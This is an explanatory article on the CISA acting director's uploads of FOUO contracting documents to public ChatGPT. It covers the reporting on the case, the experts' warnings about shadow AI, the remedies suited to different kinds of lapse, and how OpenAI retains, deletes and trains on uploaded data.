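# Security experts' warnings about shadow AI after the CISA director's ChatGPT uploads

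## What happened at CISA, and what is shadow AI?

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work that an organisation's security or IT staff have not approved. The name follows "shadow IT", an older term for software and devices that employees adopt on their own initiative. In a typical case, an employee opens ChatGPT in a browser and pastes in a long contract to get a quick summary. The employer may have no agreement with the chatbot's provider that covers the contract, and it may never learn that the text left its network. *CISA’s interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*, a trade-press article from ITPro, includes in its definition of shadow AI that security teams cannot keep track of what staff upload to unauthorised tools.

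On January 27, 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had put sensitive contracting documents into the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that defends civilian federal networks. Within two days, Bloomberg Law had used the term "shadow AI" in a headline, *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026), and security practitioners were citing the case as a warning to other employers.

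How much an upload matters depends partly on which version of a tool the employee used. A public chatbot is one that a person uses through a consumer account, on the provider's consumer terms. An approved tool is one that the organisation has cleared for work. It may be a business edition of the same chatbot, bought under a separate contract, or a system that the organisation built itself, as DHS did with DHSChat. Gottumukkala had an authorised exception, an arrangement between the two in which an organisation blocks a tool for almost everyone but lets named people use it.

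Many organisations also use data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which checks outgoing data, such as an email attachment or a file being uploaded to a website, against a set of rules. A rule might flag credit-card numbers or a phrase that the organisation puts on sensitive documents. When something matches, the software can log the transfer, warn the user, alert the security team or block the transfer, depending on its settings. A DLP alert alone therefore does not show whether the transfer went through.

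The CISA documents were marked "for official use only" (FOUO). DHS defined this marking in a 2005 management directive as covering unclassified information whose unauthorised disclosure could harm a person's privacy or welfare, the conduct of federal programmes or other operations essential to the national interest. Officials need a security clearance to read classified information, which has three levels (Confidential, Secret and Top Secret), but need only a work-related reason to read an FOUO document. DHS still does not intend FOUO documents for the public, and its staff may not share them freely.

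### The request, the uploads and the warnings

Gottumukkala joined CISA as deputy director in May 2025. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem appointed him, and he had been South Dakota's chief information officer when she was governor. CISA had no Senate-confirmed director, so he ran the agency as acting director. He had not held a cybersecurity leadership post before, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

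Almost everything the public knows about the uploads comes from one article, Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files into a public version* (2026). Its sources were four DHS officials, who were granted anonymity because they feared retribution. Some of the details come from only one of them.

Three of them said that Gottumukkala asked CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived. DHS blocked the app for its other employees at the time. One official said Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT, "and then he abused it." Politico attributes the claim of pressure only to that official.

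All four agreed that the material he put into ChatGPT included CISA contracting documents marked FOUO and that none of it was classified. Politico did not report what the contracts were for or what he wanted the chatbot to do with the documents.

Later coverage was less clear about whether the files were classified. The headline of Rude Vulture's *Acting Head of U.S. Cybersecurity Uploaded Confidential Files on Public ChatGPT* is wrong if "confidential" has its official meaning, the lowest level of classified information. The article itself correctly describes the files as unclassified. Any account that calls them classified or secret contradicts the only people known to have described them.

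All four officials said cybersecurity sensors at CISA flagged the uploads in August 2025, and one said there were several warnings in the first week of that month alone. Politico described the warnings as automated and meant to stop the theft or accidental disclosure of government material. DLP software does this, but Politico did not name the product or report that the sensors blocked anything. DHS later assessed what harm the exposures had done, which suggests that at least some of the files reached OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT.

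Two of the officials described that assessment as an internal review led by senior DHS officials. Two also said that Gottumukkala met with senior DHS officials to review what he had uploaded. One official said Joseph Mazzara, then the department's acting general counsel, was involved in assessing the harm, and another said Antoine McCord, the department's chief information officer, was involved. All four said that in August Gottumukkala also met with CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel, Spencer Fisher, to discuss what had happened and how to handle FOUO material correctly.

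DHS policy requires security officials to investigate the cause and effect of any exposure of FOUO documents and to decide whether discipline is appropriate. One of the officials told Politico that the possible outcomes range from retraining or a formal warning to the loss of a security clearance. Politico wrote that the review's conclusions were not clear, and DHS has not published any findings.

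ITPro, however, says the review found that none of the files were classified. Pandagle (2026), in *CISA Acting Director’s ChatGPT Uploads Again Draw Internal Anonymous Claims*, similarly writes that an investigation confirmed this. Both appear to have presented a remark by the four officials as a finding of the review. A reader of either article could therefore think that DHS had investigated and reached a reassuring answer. The review was meant to determine whether the exposures had harmed government security, which unclassified documents can also do.

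The four unnamed sources agreed on the main facts, and CISA's public reply did not deny the uploads. But they worked in a department where relations with Gottumukkala had broken down. That same summer he had failed a counterintelligence polygraph, a lie-detector test required for access to certain intelligence programmes; DHS called the test "unsanctioned". The Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) published a letter from five House members that dates what followed. On August 1, 2025, at least five career employees and a contractor involved in arranging the test learned that DHS had suspended their clearances, and on August 4 they learned that they were on administrative leave. According to one official, the ChatGPT warnings were coming in that same week. Staff there had good reason to fear retribution. Some may also have had reason to want him gone, so the more coloured remarks, such as the one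 about forcing CISA's hand, call for more care than the basic sequence of events.

### CISA's statement and the dispute over dates

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, told Politico by email that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that his use was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception "granted to some employees". CISA continued to block ChatGPT by default for anyone without an exception. McCarthy gave a statement in the same terms to Hansen, a reporter at the government-technology outlet MeriTalk.

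CISA confirmed that he used ChatGPT with permission. McCarthy neither confirmed nor denied that he had uploaded FOUO documents, and she did not mention the warnings or the review. She also did not explain "DHS controls", which could mean limits on what he was allowed to enter or just the monitoring that later raised the alarm.

She complicated the officials' story on one point. Politico had written that the app was blocked for other DHS employees, which makes it sound as if only Gottumukkala got special treatment. If several employees had exceptions, his was less unusual, but nobody has said how many there were or whether he was the first to ask.

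CISA's McCarthy said only that Gottumukkala was allowed to use ChatGPT. The advocacy group Public Citizen went further in *CISA Leadership’s ChatGPT Security Lapse Demands Public Hearing*, describing him as authorised to upload FOUO contracting materials. It is not known whether his permission came with conditions about what he could upload.

McCarthy said the CISA director last used ChatGPT in mid-July, but the officials said the sensors flagged his uploads in August. Politico wrote that her email appeared to dispute its timeline, and Hansen also noted the mismatch.

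Both could be right. According to Politico, the officials dated the warnings but not the uploads, so CISA's systems may have flagged in August some files that he had uploaded in July, for instance if someone checked stored web traffic records against a new set of rules. Rude Vulture describes a "routine audit" of prompts sent to ChatGPT, which would fit, but it gives no source, and Politico reported no such audit. The wording of the original report is some evidence against a delay, because automated warnings meant to stop a disclosure would normally appear at the moment of upload and are of little use two weeks later.

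Cyber Security News' *CISA Chief Uploaded Sensitive Documents into Public ChatGPT* removes the difficulty by dating the uploads to early August, but Politico's report, which it cites, does not support that date. If Gottumukkala was still uploading files in August, CISA misdated his last use, and he may have been acting without permission by then, since CISA never said when the exception expired. If he stopped in July, he was covered by the exception throughout, and the open question is whether its terms allowed FOUO material. The sensors' logs would settle the date of the uploads, but DHS has not released them.

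### Grassley's eight questions

The political response came quickly. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that Gottumukkala was "in over his head, if not unfit to lead". The more consequential step came from a Republican, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. In a letter to Gottumukkala of February 5, 2026, Grassley (2026) put eight questions and asked for answers by February 19. In shortened form they were:

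1. Is Politico's reporting accurate, allegation by allegation?
2. Why did Gottumukkala seek permission to use the public version of ChatGPT, and on what basis did he get it?
3. What was the "short-term and limited" scope of his use, and what was the actual scope?
4. Did anyone give him guidance about that scope?
5. Which documents did he upload? (Grassley asked for a list and for copies.)
6. What did the internal review find? (He asked for an unredacted copy.)
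7. Has anyone tried to get OpenAI to remove the documents, and if not, why not?
8. Has he gone on using public ChatGPT for official business, and does he plan to?

The questions closely match the gaps in the record. The third separates what CISA said about the permission from what Gottumukkala did with it. The seventh is whether the government tried to get its documents back, which neither McCarthy nor the four officials had addressed.

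The fifth bears on the claim, made in several articles, that Gottumukkala uploaded "at least four" documents. Grassley gives no number in his letter, and the figure cannot have come from him because Pandagle printed it a week earlier, on January 29. Pandagle attributes it to an internal CISA audit but doesn't say who described the audit. Rude Vulture repeats the figure without a source. Politico, whose reporting both articles otherwise draw on, gave no count. It did cite four officials, and a writer might have mistakenly applied that number to the documents, but that is a guess. The figure will remain unconfirmed until DHS or CISA releases a list.

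By early December 2026, no reply to Grassley had come to light, nor had a published version of the review. In May 2026 journalists reported that a contractor's employee had left passwords and cloud keys for CISA systems in a public folder on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala's successor about this on June 11 and briefly recalled his February letter. He still wrote of "allegations" that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information, and he did not mention an answer. The omission is weak evidence that none had come, since in the same passage he listed older letters to CISA without saying whether anyone had replied to them. But he would probably have used firmer words if he had received the list of documents and the unredacted review.

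An outside investigation could fill the gap, but none into the uploads is publicly known. In their March 13 letter, the five House members asked the inspectors general of DHS and the intelligence community to investigate Gottumukkala's conduct. Their request was about the polygraph and the suspended staff and did not involve ChatGPT.

### The reassignment

On February 26, 2026, a week after Grassley's deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala from CISA to department headquarters, where he became director of strategic implementation. Nick Andersen, who had led the agency's cybersecurity division, became CISA's acting director.

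DHS did not say that Gottumukkala lost his job because of the uploads, though the timing may suggest it. A DHS official praised his "remarkable job in a thankless task", and in Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* a senior official presents the new post as part of Noem's campaign against waste, fraud and abuse. Journalists covering the move listed the uploads among several troubles. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) mentions them along with the failed polygraph and an attempt in January to reassign Costello, the chief information officer who had met with Gottumukkala about the FOUO files. Other political appointees blocked that attempt, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that Gottumukkala succeeded in removing Costello on February 26, hours before losing his own position.

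With so many grievances involved, nobody outside DHS can say how much the uploads mattered, if at all. There is no public record that the department disciplined him for them. In November, the president put forward a new nominee after CISA had gone nearly 22 months without a confirmed director, according to *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

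## What did the experts say, and did the case fit their warning?

Within a week of Politico's report, trade journalists had quoted security executives, a data consultant and an ethicist. None of them claimed to know more about the uploads than Politico had printed. They used the case to advise other employers, but disagreed about what had gone wrong and therefore about what employers should do.

### Lost control and "urgent controls"

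ITPro spoke to executives at two security companies. Alastair Paterson, chief executive and co-founder of Harmonic Security, called the uploads "obviously embarrassing but not without precedent", since Pentagon staff had reportedly used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek for days before the department blocked it. He concluded that any organisation is vulnerable to shadow AI and that "urgent controls" are needed.

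He did not specify the controls. He could have meant blocking chatbots on the office network, requiring approval to use them, or inspecting what people paste into them. CISA already did some version of all three, and at least some of the documents apparently got out anyway. An employer with none of these controls may well need them, but the CISA case is weak evidence for that. It better supports a narrower worry, that a senior person can get permission to bypass the block and the sensors may then only raise an alarm.

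Carl Wearn, head of threat intelligence analysis and future operations at Mimecast, told ITPro that once someone has entered a contract or an internal email into a public AI model, "control is lost in seconds", and there is often no clear way to get the text back or to know where it may turn up next. Whether the employer can get the text back depends on how long the provider keeps it and whether it deletes files on request. The risk of the text turning up elsewhere depends on whether the provider trains models on it and whether those models can reproduce it. An answer to Grassley's question about removing the CISA documents from OpenAI's systems would have tested Wearn's claim that text is often hard to get back.

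Neither man recommended data-loss prevention (DLP) by name in ITPro's article. Wearn advised managers to set clear guidelines with their staff, and organisations to establish governance frameworks, meaning rules and approval procedures for who may use which AI tool for what. Detailed advice about DLP came mostly from security vendors' posts. Vendors soon wrote about the case. In *Cybersecurity Leader Uploads Sensitive Files to AI* (2026), published on February 3, CyberHoot, a company that sells security-awareness training, credited automated controls with catching the uploads.

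### Why people paste documents into chatbots

ITPro's article contradicts itself on the causes of shadow AI. It paraphrases Wearn as saying that workers who use unapproved tools mean no harm and are "simply being careless", but two sentences later it quotes him as saying that shadow AI is spreading "because people are under pressure to move faster, not because they are careless". The quotation is the better guide to what he thinks. The difference matters because an employer that blames carelessness will turn to training and reprimands, while one that blames pressure has to look at deadlines and workloads, or give people an approved tool as fast as the one they are using secretly.

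Chris Hutchins, founder and chief executive of Hutchins Data Strategy Consulting, gave a different explanation in Breen's *Cybersecurity Chief's AI Slip Sparks Federal Security Review*, an article for the security outlet KBI.Media. He said that chatbots are informal and take almost no effort to use, which lowers the psychological barriers that normally make people careful with sensitive information. Attaching a contract to an email means choosing a recipient, which may make the sender consider whether that person should have it, but pasting the contract into a chat box involves no such step. Hutchins offered no evidence for this effect, though it is plausible and would add to the one Wearn described, in which pressure gives employees a reason to paste in the document.

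Hutchins also said that the uploads were fundamentally "not an AI problem" but one of governance and workflows. This is slightly at odds with his remark about the interface, which is a feature of the AI tool. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that any site with easy uploads, such as a free translation service or a file converter, creates the same temptation, and that employers should have had rules for such sites long ago. In *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years* (Arko-Adjei, 2026), a cybersecurity consultant makes a related complaint about shadow AI in general. She argues that organisations are now rushing out AI policies and that many are repeating earlier governance mistakes. If she is right, an employer that sets guidelines, as Wearn advises, may not solve much just by publishing them.

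Irina Raicu, director of internet ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, told Breen that education about the privacy and security implications of AI had been "largely missing from the massive push toward AI adoption", and that organisations and individuals do not seem to learn from each other's documented failures. CISA was making such a push. MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception* reports that the agency's spokeswoman, after describing Gottumukkala's permission to use ChatGPT, said CISA was "unwavering" in its commitment to AI and cited an executive order from President Trump.

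It is less clear that Gottumukkala lacked education about the risks. He had run a state's information technology and was leading the agency that advises others on protecting data. Bloomberg Law took nearly the opposite view from Raicu's, writing that company and government officials keep using public chatbots because they are convenient, even though the security and privacy risks are widely known and approved business tools are spreading. If that is right, another course on the risks would change little. Bloomberg Law also consulted Jennifer Ewbank, formerly the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation, but her opinion is behind the paywall.

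Raicu also said risk would keep increasing until AI enthusiasts could explain indirect prompt injections as well as they explain ordinary prompting. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as a web page or an attached file, hoping the model will follow it as if the user had given it. Nobody has suggested that this happened at CISA, where the reported problem was what a person put into the chatbot. An employee who knows never to upload a contract can still be exposed to an injection, so training that covers only confidential documents would leave out this risk.

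### The boss's example

Several commentators thought Gottumukkala's rank was what mattered. Wearn told ITPro that "leadership, accountability, and clarity" now matter as much as the technology, and the article set his remark beside a survey by the security vendor BlackFog in which many executives put speed ahead of privacy. Monica Parks, chief information officer of the American bank Bank3, went much further. In *The CISA ChatGPT incident*, published on the website of the banking-software company Tyfone, she called the case "a leadership crisis that should shake every organization to its core". A security strategist made the argument most plainly on CISO Platform, a site for chief information security officers. The post, *What it Looks like When Cybersecurity Leadership Fails*, said that the head of an organisation that writes and enforces security policy should understand and follow it.

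That principle is hard to dispute, but it applies here only if Gottumukkala broke the policy. Breen wondered whether Gottumukkala had "bypassed the very controls" that CISA promotes. He did not bypass the block on ChatGPT, since he followed the procedure for lifting it. He may have broken the separate rules on FOUO documents.

Breen also reported that critics online objected that rules fail when they bend for leaders. Some other employees had exceptions too, but the critics have a point about how CISA decided on Gottumukkala's. He made his request to the information office of the agency he was running, so the people judging whether it was safe worked for him. Even if he applied no pressure, an employer would do better to send such requests to someone the applicant does not supervise. At CISA, that could have been someone at the department's headquarters.

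Grassley wrote in his letter that protecting sensitive information "starts at the top". Public Citizen, whose Big Tech accountability advocate J.B. Branch commented on the case, called for a public hearing. Both were demanding oversight of one official, which would help establish what happened but would be of little use to an ordinary company.

### What the commentators sell

Most of the people who advised employers also earn money from the problem. Harmonic Security sells software that detects sensitive data in what employees enter into AI tools, so the urgent controls Paterson calls for are the kind his company sells. Mimecast is best known for email security and also sells data-protection products and staff training. Hutchins and Arko-Adjei, who both think organisations need better governance, run consultancies. Raicu works for a university centre and has no product to sell. Parks works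 for a bank, which buys security products, though a vendor published her article.

The experts' commercial interest does not make their claims false. Security companies see more of what employees do with chatbots than almost anyone else, because their software monitors it, and people often start a company because they already believe the problem is real. Some of what the experts told ITPro is also easy to check against other evidence. For example, a provider's terms and practice will show whether Wearn is right that an employer often cannot retrieve an uploaded document.

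The interest matters more for claims that nobody can check in this way, such as Paterson's claim of urgency. "Urgent" is a judgement about how shadow AI compares with everything else a security budget could pay for, such as replacing old software or protecting passwords, and he gave ITPro no figures for that comparison. A buyer has reason to discount his judgement more heavily than Wearn's description of what happens to a file.

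The commentators' agreement is also weaker evidence than it might seem. ITPro quoted two people from the security industry and a survey from a third security company. Nobody quoted by ITPro or Breen argued that uploading a few unclassified contracting documents to a chatbot was a minor matter, although a reasonable person could think so. That may be because nobody believes it, or because reporters seeking comment on a security lapse mostly hear from people whose job is to warn about such lapses. Breen's outlet also has its own interest, because it belongs to a group that runs a specialist marketing agency and a headhunting firm in the security business.

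### Was it shadow AI?

ITPro defines shadow AI as use that lacks express authorisation and involves uploads the security team cannot track. Other definitions are similar. *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, from DNV, a risk-management company that also advises on cybersecurity, describes "unregulated, invisible use" that bypasses an organisation's normal controls. *The Real Significant Threat of Shadow AI*, from the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, applies the term to tools that employees use without official approval from their IT department.

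On any of these definitions, the case looks like a poor example. Gottumukkala had permission, and CISA's sensors flagged the uploads. CISA's own staff knew in August, whereas Breen writes that problems of this kind rarely surface at the moment of use and tend to emerge later, in audits, customer enquiries or legal proceedings. Bloomberg Law used the term "shadow AI" in its headline but reported in the second paragraph that he had a temporary exception. Breen's article, which treats the exception as the core of the controversy, does not use the term.

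DNV's explanation of shadow AI doesn't fit the case any better. DNV argues that when an employer refuses to provide a controlled way of using AI, staff keep using it out of sight. But DHS had provided a controlled tool, DHSChat. TechRepublic's *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as configured to keep what users type inside federal networks while still letting them experiment. Gottumukkala had that option but openly asked for ChatGPT, either as well or instead.

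There is still a serious case for calling the uploads shadow AI, because permission to use a tool need not cover every document a person could put into it. A hospital may let its staff use a translation website for visitor leaflets but not for patients' records. If CISA allowed Gottumukkala to use ChatGPT only for drafting and summarising public material, then uploading FOUO contracts was an unapproved use of an approved tool. According to TechRepublic, DHS officials examined whether the uploads had violated departmental policy as well as whether they had done damage. The officials would have had little reason to ask about a violation if the exception had plainly allowed everything.

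CISA may also have had only a partial view of what the director was doing, though the evidence for this is weak. Pandagle writes that he disclosed the uploads during the investigation. If the investigators needed him to tell them which files he had used, the sensors had shown them only part of his activity, and CISA was partly in the position that ITPro's definition describes. But investigators normally question the person concerned, even when they have complete logs.

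The disagreement is therefore about whether "unapproved" describes the tool or the use. ITPro and Communications of the ACM both write about unapproved tools, and by that definition the director's use of ChatGPT was not shadow AI while the permission lasted. Extending the term to unapproved uses would include this case, but it would also include every breach of a data rule that involved an AI product, even the company's own chatbot, which its security team chose and monitors. The term would then no longer identify the problem it was coined for, which is that the employer does not know the tool is in use.

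The narrower reading is more useful. On that reading, the CISA case is best described as possible misuse of an approved tool, unless the uploads continued after the exception ended. This label affects the choice of remedy, but some of the warnings in ITPro still apply. Wearn's point about losing control of a document applies equally whether or not someone approved the chatbot, because approval within CISA doesn't change what OpenAI receives.

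### Which remedy for which mistake

The commentators tended to conflate situations that differ in whether the employer has approved the tool and whether the employer permits that kind of data in it. For an unapproved tool, "permitted" data means information that the employer would let staff share with any outsider, such as text it has already published. The examples in the table involve a fictional procurement officer who wants a summary of some documents.

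| | Data permitted | Data not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool approved | The officer puts a published call for bids into the company's business chatbot. This is ordinary use. The employer need only review the approval from time to time. | The officer puts a bidder's confidential prices into the same chatbot, although its rules exclude them. The remedy is a clear data rule that users have seen, training on it, and a check on what they upload. |
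| Tool not approved | The officer puts the published call for bids into a personal chatbot account. This is shadow AI with little at stake. The remedy is an approved tool that does the job, or quick approval of this one. | The officer puts the confidential prices into the personal account. This is shadow AI of the kind the experts warned about. The remedy is to find and block the tool, offer an approved one, and ask the provider to delete the data. |

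A measure that works in one kind of case can be useless in another. Blocking chatbots does not stop people whom the employer has exempted from the block. An approved alternative helps an officer who used a personal account because nothing else was available, but Gottumukkala used ChatGPT even though he had DHSChat. A list of data that staff may put into the company chatbot does little about someone who secretly uses a different one. Checking the content of uploads can help when the data is the problem, provided that the traffic passes through the employer's systems. DNV points out that an employee can leak confidential information by sending a chatbot a screenshot from a personal device, which such a check would not catch.

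The commentators' advice applies to different parts of the table. Paterson's "urgent controls" would help most against unapproved tools or, if he meant inspecting content, against forbidden uploads to approved ones. Wearn's clear guidelines suit an employee who has a legitimate tool but does not know its limits. The education Raicu recommends could help with forbidden data in either row, but only if the employee would have acted differently with better information. Hutchins's concern with governance covers the approval itself, including who grants an exception and on what conditions.

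The CISA case belongs in one of three cells, depending on the terms of the exception. It most likely belongs at the top right, as forbidden data in an approved tool. The August meeting about the correct handling of FOUO material would make sense if CISA's chief counsel thought the director had mishandled it. The sensors' warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because monitoring software can flag a marked document even when its user has special permission. CISA has never said that the director broke a condition of the exception.

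The case may also belong in the top left of the table. If Public Citizen is right that his permission covered the FOUO material itself, he did what the agency had allowed, and whoever approved it made the mistake. The table understates the employer's fault in that situation because it doesn't consider whether the permission was sensible. Training the user would not address that mistake. CISA would need a better way of deciding on exceptions, with a check on what the provider may do with government documents and an approver who does not report to the applicant.

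The conflicting dates leave open whether some of the uploads came after the exception had expired. If they did, those uploads belong at the bottom right, and the shadow AI label clearly fits them. The obvious remedy would then have been to cut off access to ChatGPT automatically on the day the exception expired. Only the bottom left cell, where the data was permitted but the tool was not, can be ruled out, because putting FOUO documents into a public chatbot was not permitted without a valid exception.

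The exception may also have said nothing about documents, a possibility the yes-or-no table does not show. Grassley seems to have had this in mind when he asked for any "guidance, policy, or scoping documents". The general rules on FOUO material would presumably still have applied, which puts the uploads at the top right of the table. But a user whose information office has just unblocked a tool for him could believe in good faith that he may use it for his normal work, and much of an agency director's normal work involves documents that are not public. A reprimand would do little to prevent another such case. A sentence in the exception saying which documents it covers would do more, and it is the easiest measure the case suggests.

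### Freestone's argument about AI agents

In September 2026, more than seven months after the first wave of comment, Tim Freestone focused on the approval in a TechRepublic article, *CISA's ChatGPT Incident Exposes a Bigger AI Governance Problem* (Freestone, 2026). He observes that the exposure needed no attacker and began with an authorised user, an approved exception and an ordinary work task. From this he argues that approving a tool is not the same as governing each action that people take through it. His argument describes the top row of the table well, and it fits what is known of the case better than the calls to stop unauthorised tools do.

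Freestone is mainly concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and may have access to a company's files and email. A chatbot user chooses each document to upload, but someone who gives an agent a folder of contracts and asks it to compare suppliers may never choose a document, because the agent decides which files to open and where to send the results. A single approval then covers a long series of actions that nobody has reviewed individually. Freestone concludes that organisations must be able to say who is accountable for each agent and for the authority it exercises.

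The CISA case supports the premise of this argument better than its conclusion. It shows that permission to use a tool can leave open what a person may do with it. But there is no report of an agent at CISA. According to Politico's sources, a named official uploaded the documents himself, and his colleagues knew whom to ask about them. Accountability in Freestone's sense was clear enough, but the scope of the permission remains unclear. An employer could list a responsible person for every agent and still have an exception that doesn't mention sensitive documents.

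He also states the facts with more certainty than the evidence supports. He dates the uploads to between mid-July and early August 2025 and repeats the unconfirmed figure of at least four, linking to Grassley's letter, which supports neither. His article therefore doesn't confirm the dates or the number, though his argument would hold even if only one FOUO document had been uploaded under a vague exception.

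Freestone, too, works for a company that sells products meant to fill the kind of gap he identifies in his article. Kiteworks' *Security and Compliance Blog* lists him as the company's chief strategy officer, promoted in 2026 after about five years as head of marketing. According to Smart Industry's *Tim Freestone*, a short profile, Kiteworks secures sensitive content that organisations send by email, file transfer and similar channels. His posts on the company blog include pieces on access control for AI agents and on keeping AI assistants away from data they should not see.

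Some support for his wider claim came five days later from a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY. The survey found that businesses take AI governance seriously but that their plans lag behind the agents they already use, as Geller (2026) reported in *Companies’ AI strategies don’t account for their agentic tools*. EY advises companies on AI governance, so it is also an interested party, though it sells a different product. The finding concerns plans and does not measure how often agents have sent confidential documents where they should not.

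## What happens to a document uploaded to a public chatbot?

Two claims about the CISA uploads can be checked against OpenAI's own terms. Wearn said that control over a document is lost in seconds and that there is often no clear way to get it back. Politico said that OpenAI can use anything uploaded to public ChatGPT to help answer other users' prompts. Both claims are partly right, to a degree that depends on the type of account, its settings and, for uploads made in 2025, the month of deletion.

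### From the browser to OpenAI's servers

When a procurement officer attaches a 20-page contract to a ChatGPT conversation and asks for a summary, the browser encrypts the file and sends it to OpenAI. The encryption protects the contract from anyone tapping the connection, but OpenAI's servers have to decrypt it to extract the text. They then put the relevant passages and the officer's request into the model's context, which is the text it uses to write a reply. The officer gets a summary within a minute, and OpenAI now has a complete copy of the contract on computers that the employer does not run.

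The terms for summer 2025 are in a privacy policy that OpenAI updated on June 27. The version published as OpenAI's *Korea privacy policy* (2025), which also has a section for US states, lists prompts and uploaded files among the data the company collects. It lets OpenAI share data with vendors such as cloud hosts and safety-monitoring services, and it sets no fixed period for keeping saved chats. In a court filing that June, OpenAI (2025) said it stored consumers' past conversations unless they indicated otherwise, partly so that they could reread them. The rule is the same today, so if the officer does nothing, the contract stays in the account indefinitely.

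People may also read the document. OpenAI says on its current help page about consumer services that a limited number of staff and contractors may look at what users submit to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or fix faults, handle legal matters, or improve its models if the user has not opted out. It logs each access and asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". The 2025 policy was less specific about who could read what. Nobody has reported that anyone at OpenAI opened the CISA files, and because the company has hundreds of millions of users, its reviewers can have seen only a small fraction of what was submitted.

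### Deleting the file

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), when a consumer deleted a chat in mid-2025, it disappeared from the account immediately, and the company scheduled it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it had to keep it for legal or security reasons. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), whose current version dates from September 10, retains the 30-day rule. It also exempts content that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, if the user allowed training. De-identifying a text removes what links it to a person, but it could leave in other details that may be sensitive, such as the price in a contract and the system being bought.

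Deleting a chat no longer always deletes the files uploaded to it. An older OpenAI help page, headed by a notice about "recent legal developments," told users to delete a file by deleting the chat in which they had uploaded it. But ChatGPT now automatically saves eligible uploads to a file store, as OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* explains, and deleting the chat leaves the saved copy in place. An officer who truthfully tells the security team that the chat has been deleted may therefore still have the contract in the account.

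The main obstacle for an employer is that the account belongs to the employee. Administrators can often export or delete what staff put into a work account, but according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, a personal workspace stays under the user's control unless an organisation has verified or claimed it. If the employee has left the company or refuses to help, the employer has to ask OpenAI and cannot inspect OpenAI's servers to check whether the file is gone.

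OpenAI generally acts on deletion requests from users themselves. In 2024 it received 751,976 such requests worldwide and completed 739,248, about 98%, at least in part, according to OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). Those requests came from individuals exercising privacy rights, so the figure is weak evidence of how the company would treat an employer trying to recover a contract. Wearn's second claim is fair for an employer who finds out late and has no access to the account, but too strong if a cooperative employee still has the login.

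### The court order of 2025

For several months in 2025, OpenAI could not delete users' chats as it had promised. The New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement, and they suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get paywalled articles were especially likely to delete their chats. On May 13, a federal magistrate judge granted the publishers' request to preserve the chats. *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed OpenAI to set aside all "output log data" that it would otherwise delete, even if the user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. District judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on June 26, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

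The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT (Free, Plus and Pro) and the Team plan for small businesses, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI's duty to set aside newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025. However, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) requires OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI says the remainder is limited user data from April to September 2025 that only a small legal and security team can access.

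The order therefore covered consumer chats from the months of the CISA uploads. If Gottumukkala or a colleague deleted the chats in August 2025, after the sensors had detected the uploads, OpenAI had to keep a copy. If they waited until October, the ordinary 30-day rule applied again, and the chats may well be gone. Deleting the chats promptly would thus have preserved the text for longer than waiting. Similarly, a request to OpenAI to remove the documents, which Grassley asked about in February, could not have fully succeeded if someone had made it straight away.

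It is less certain that the order covered the uploaded files. Wang did not define "output log data" in the order or mention attachments. OpenAI publicly described the demand as covering user content, so text pasted into a prompt is probably in the preserved logs. ChatGPT's replies certainly should be, but the original PDF may not be. For a short contract, that might make little difference, since a good summary in ChatGPT's reply would contain most of what an outsider would want to know.

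The preserved logs probably still exist, since the parties were waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). They may be incomplete, though. The publishers, OpenAI's opponents in the case, asked the court in July 2026 to punish the company (ABC News, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs. If that is true, OpenAI has lost some of what it was supposed to keep, and outsiders have even less chance of knowing whether a particular chat survives.

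### Training on a file and showing it to someone

Politico's claim accurately describes what OpenAI is allowed to do. The June 2025 policy let the company train its models on consumers' content unless they opted out, and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) confirms that this is still the default. The opt-out covers only new conversations, so an officer who switches training off after uploading a contract does not exempt that contract. Temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history, are also exempt from training.

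ChatGPT does not search through everybody's uploads when it composes an answer. Content from a file in a conversation is visible only to the user who uploaded it, according to OpenAI's page on deleting files. ChatGPT can now reuse a person's saved files and memories in that person's other chats, but this doesn't make them available to other users.

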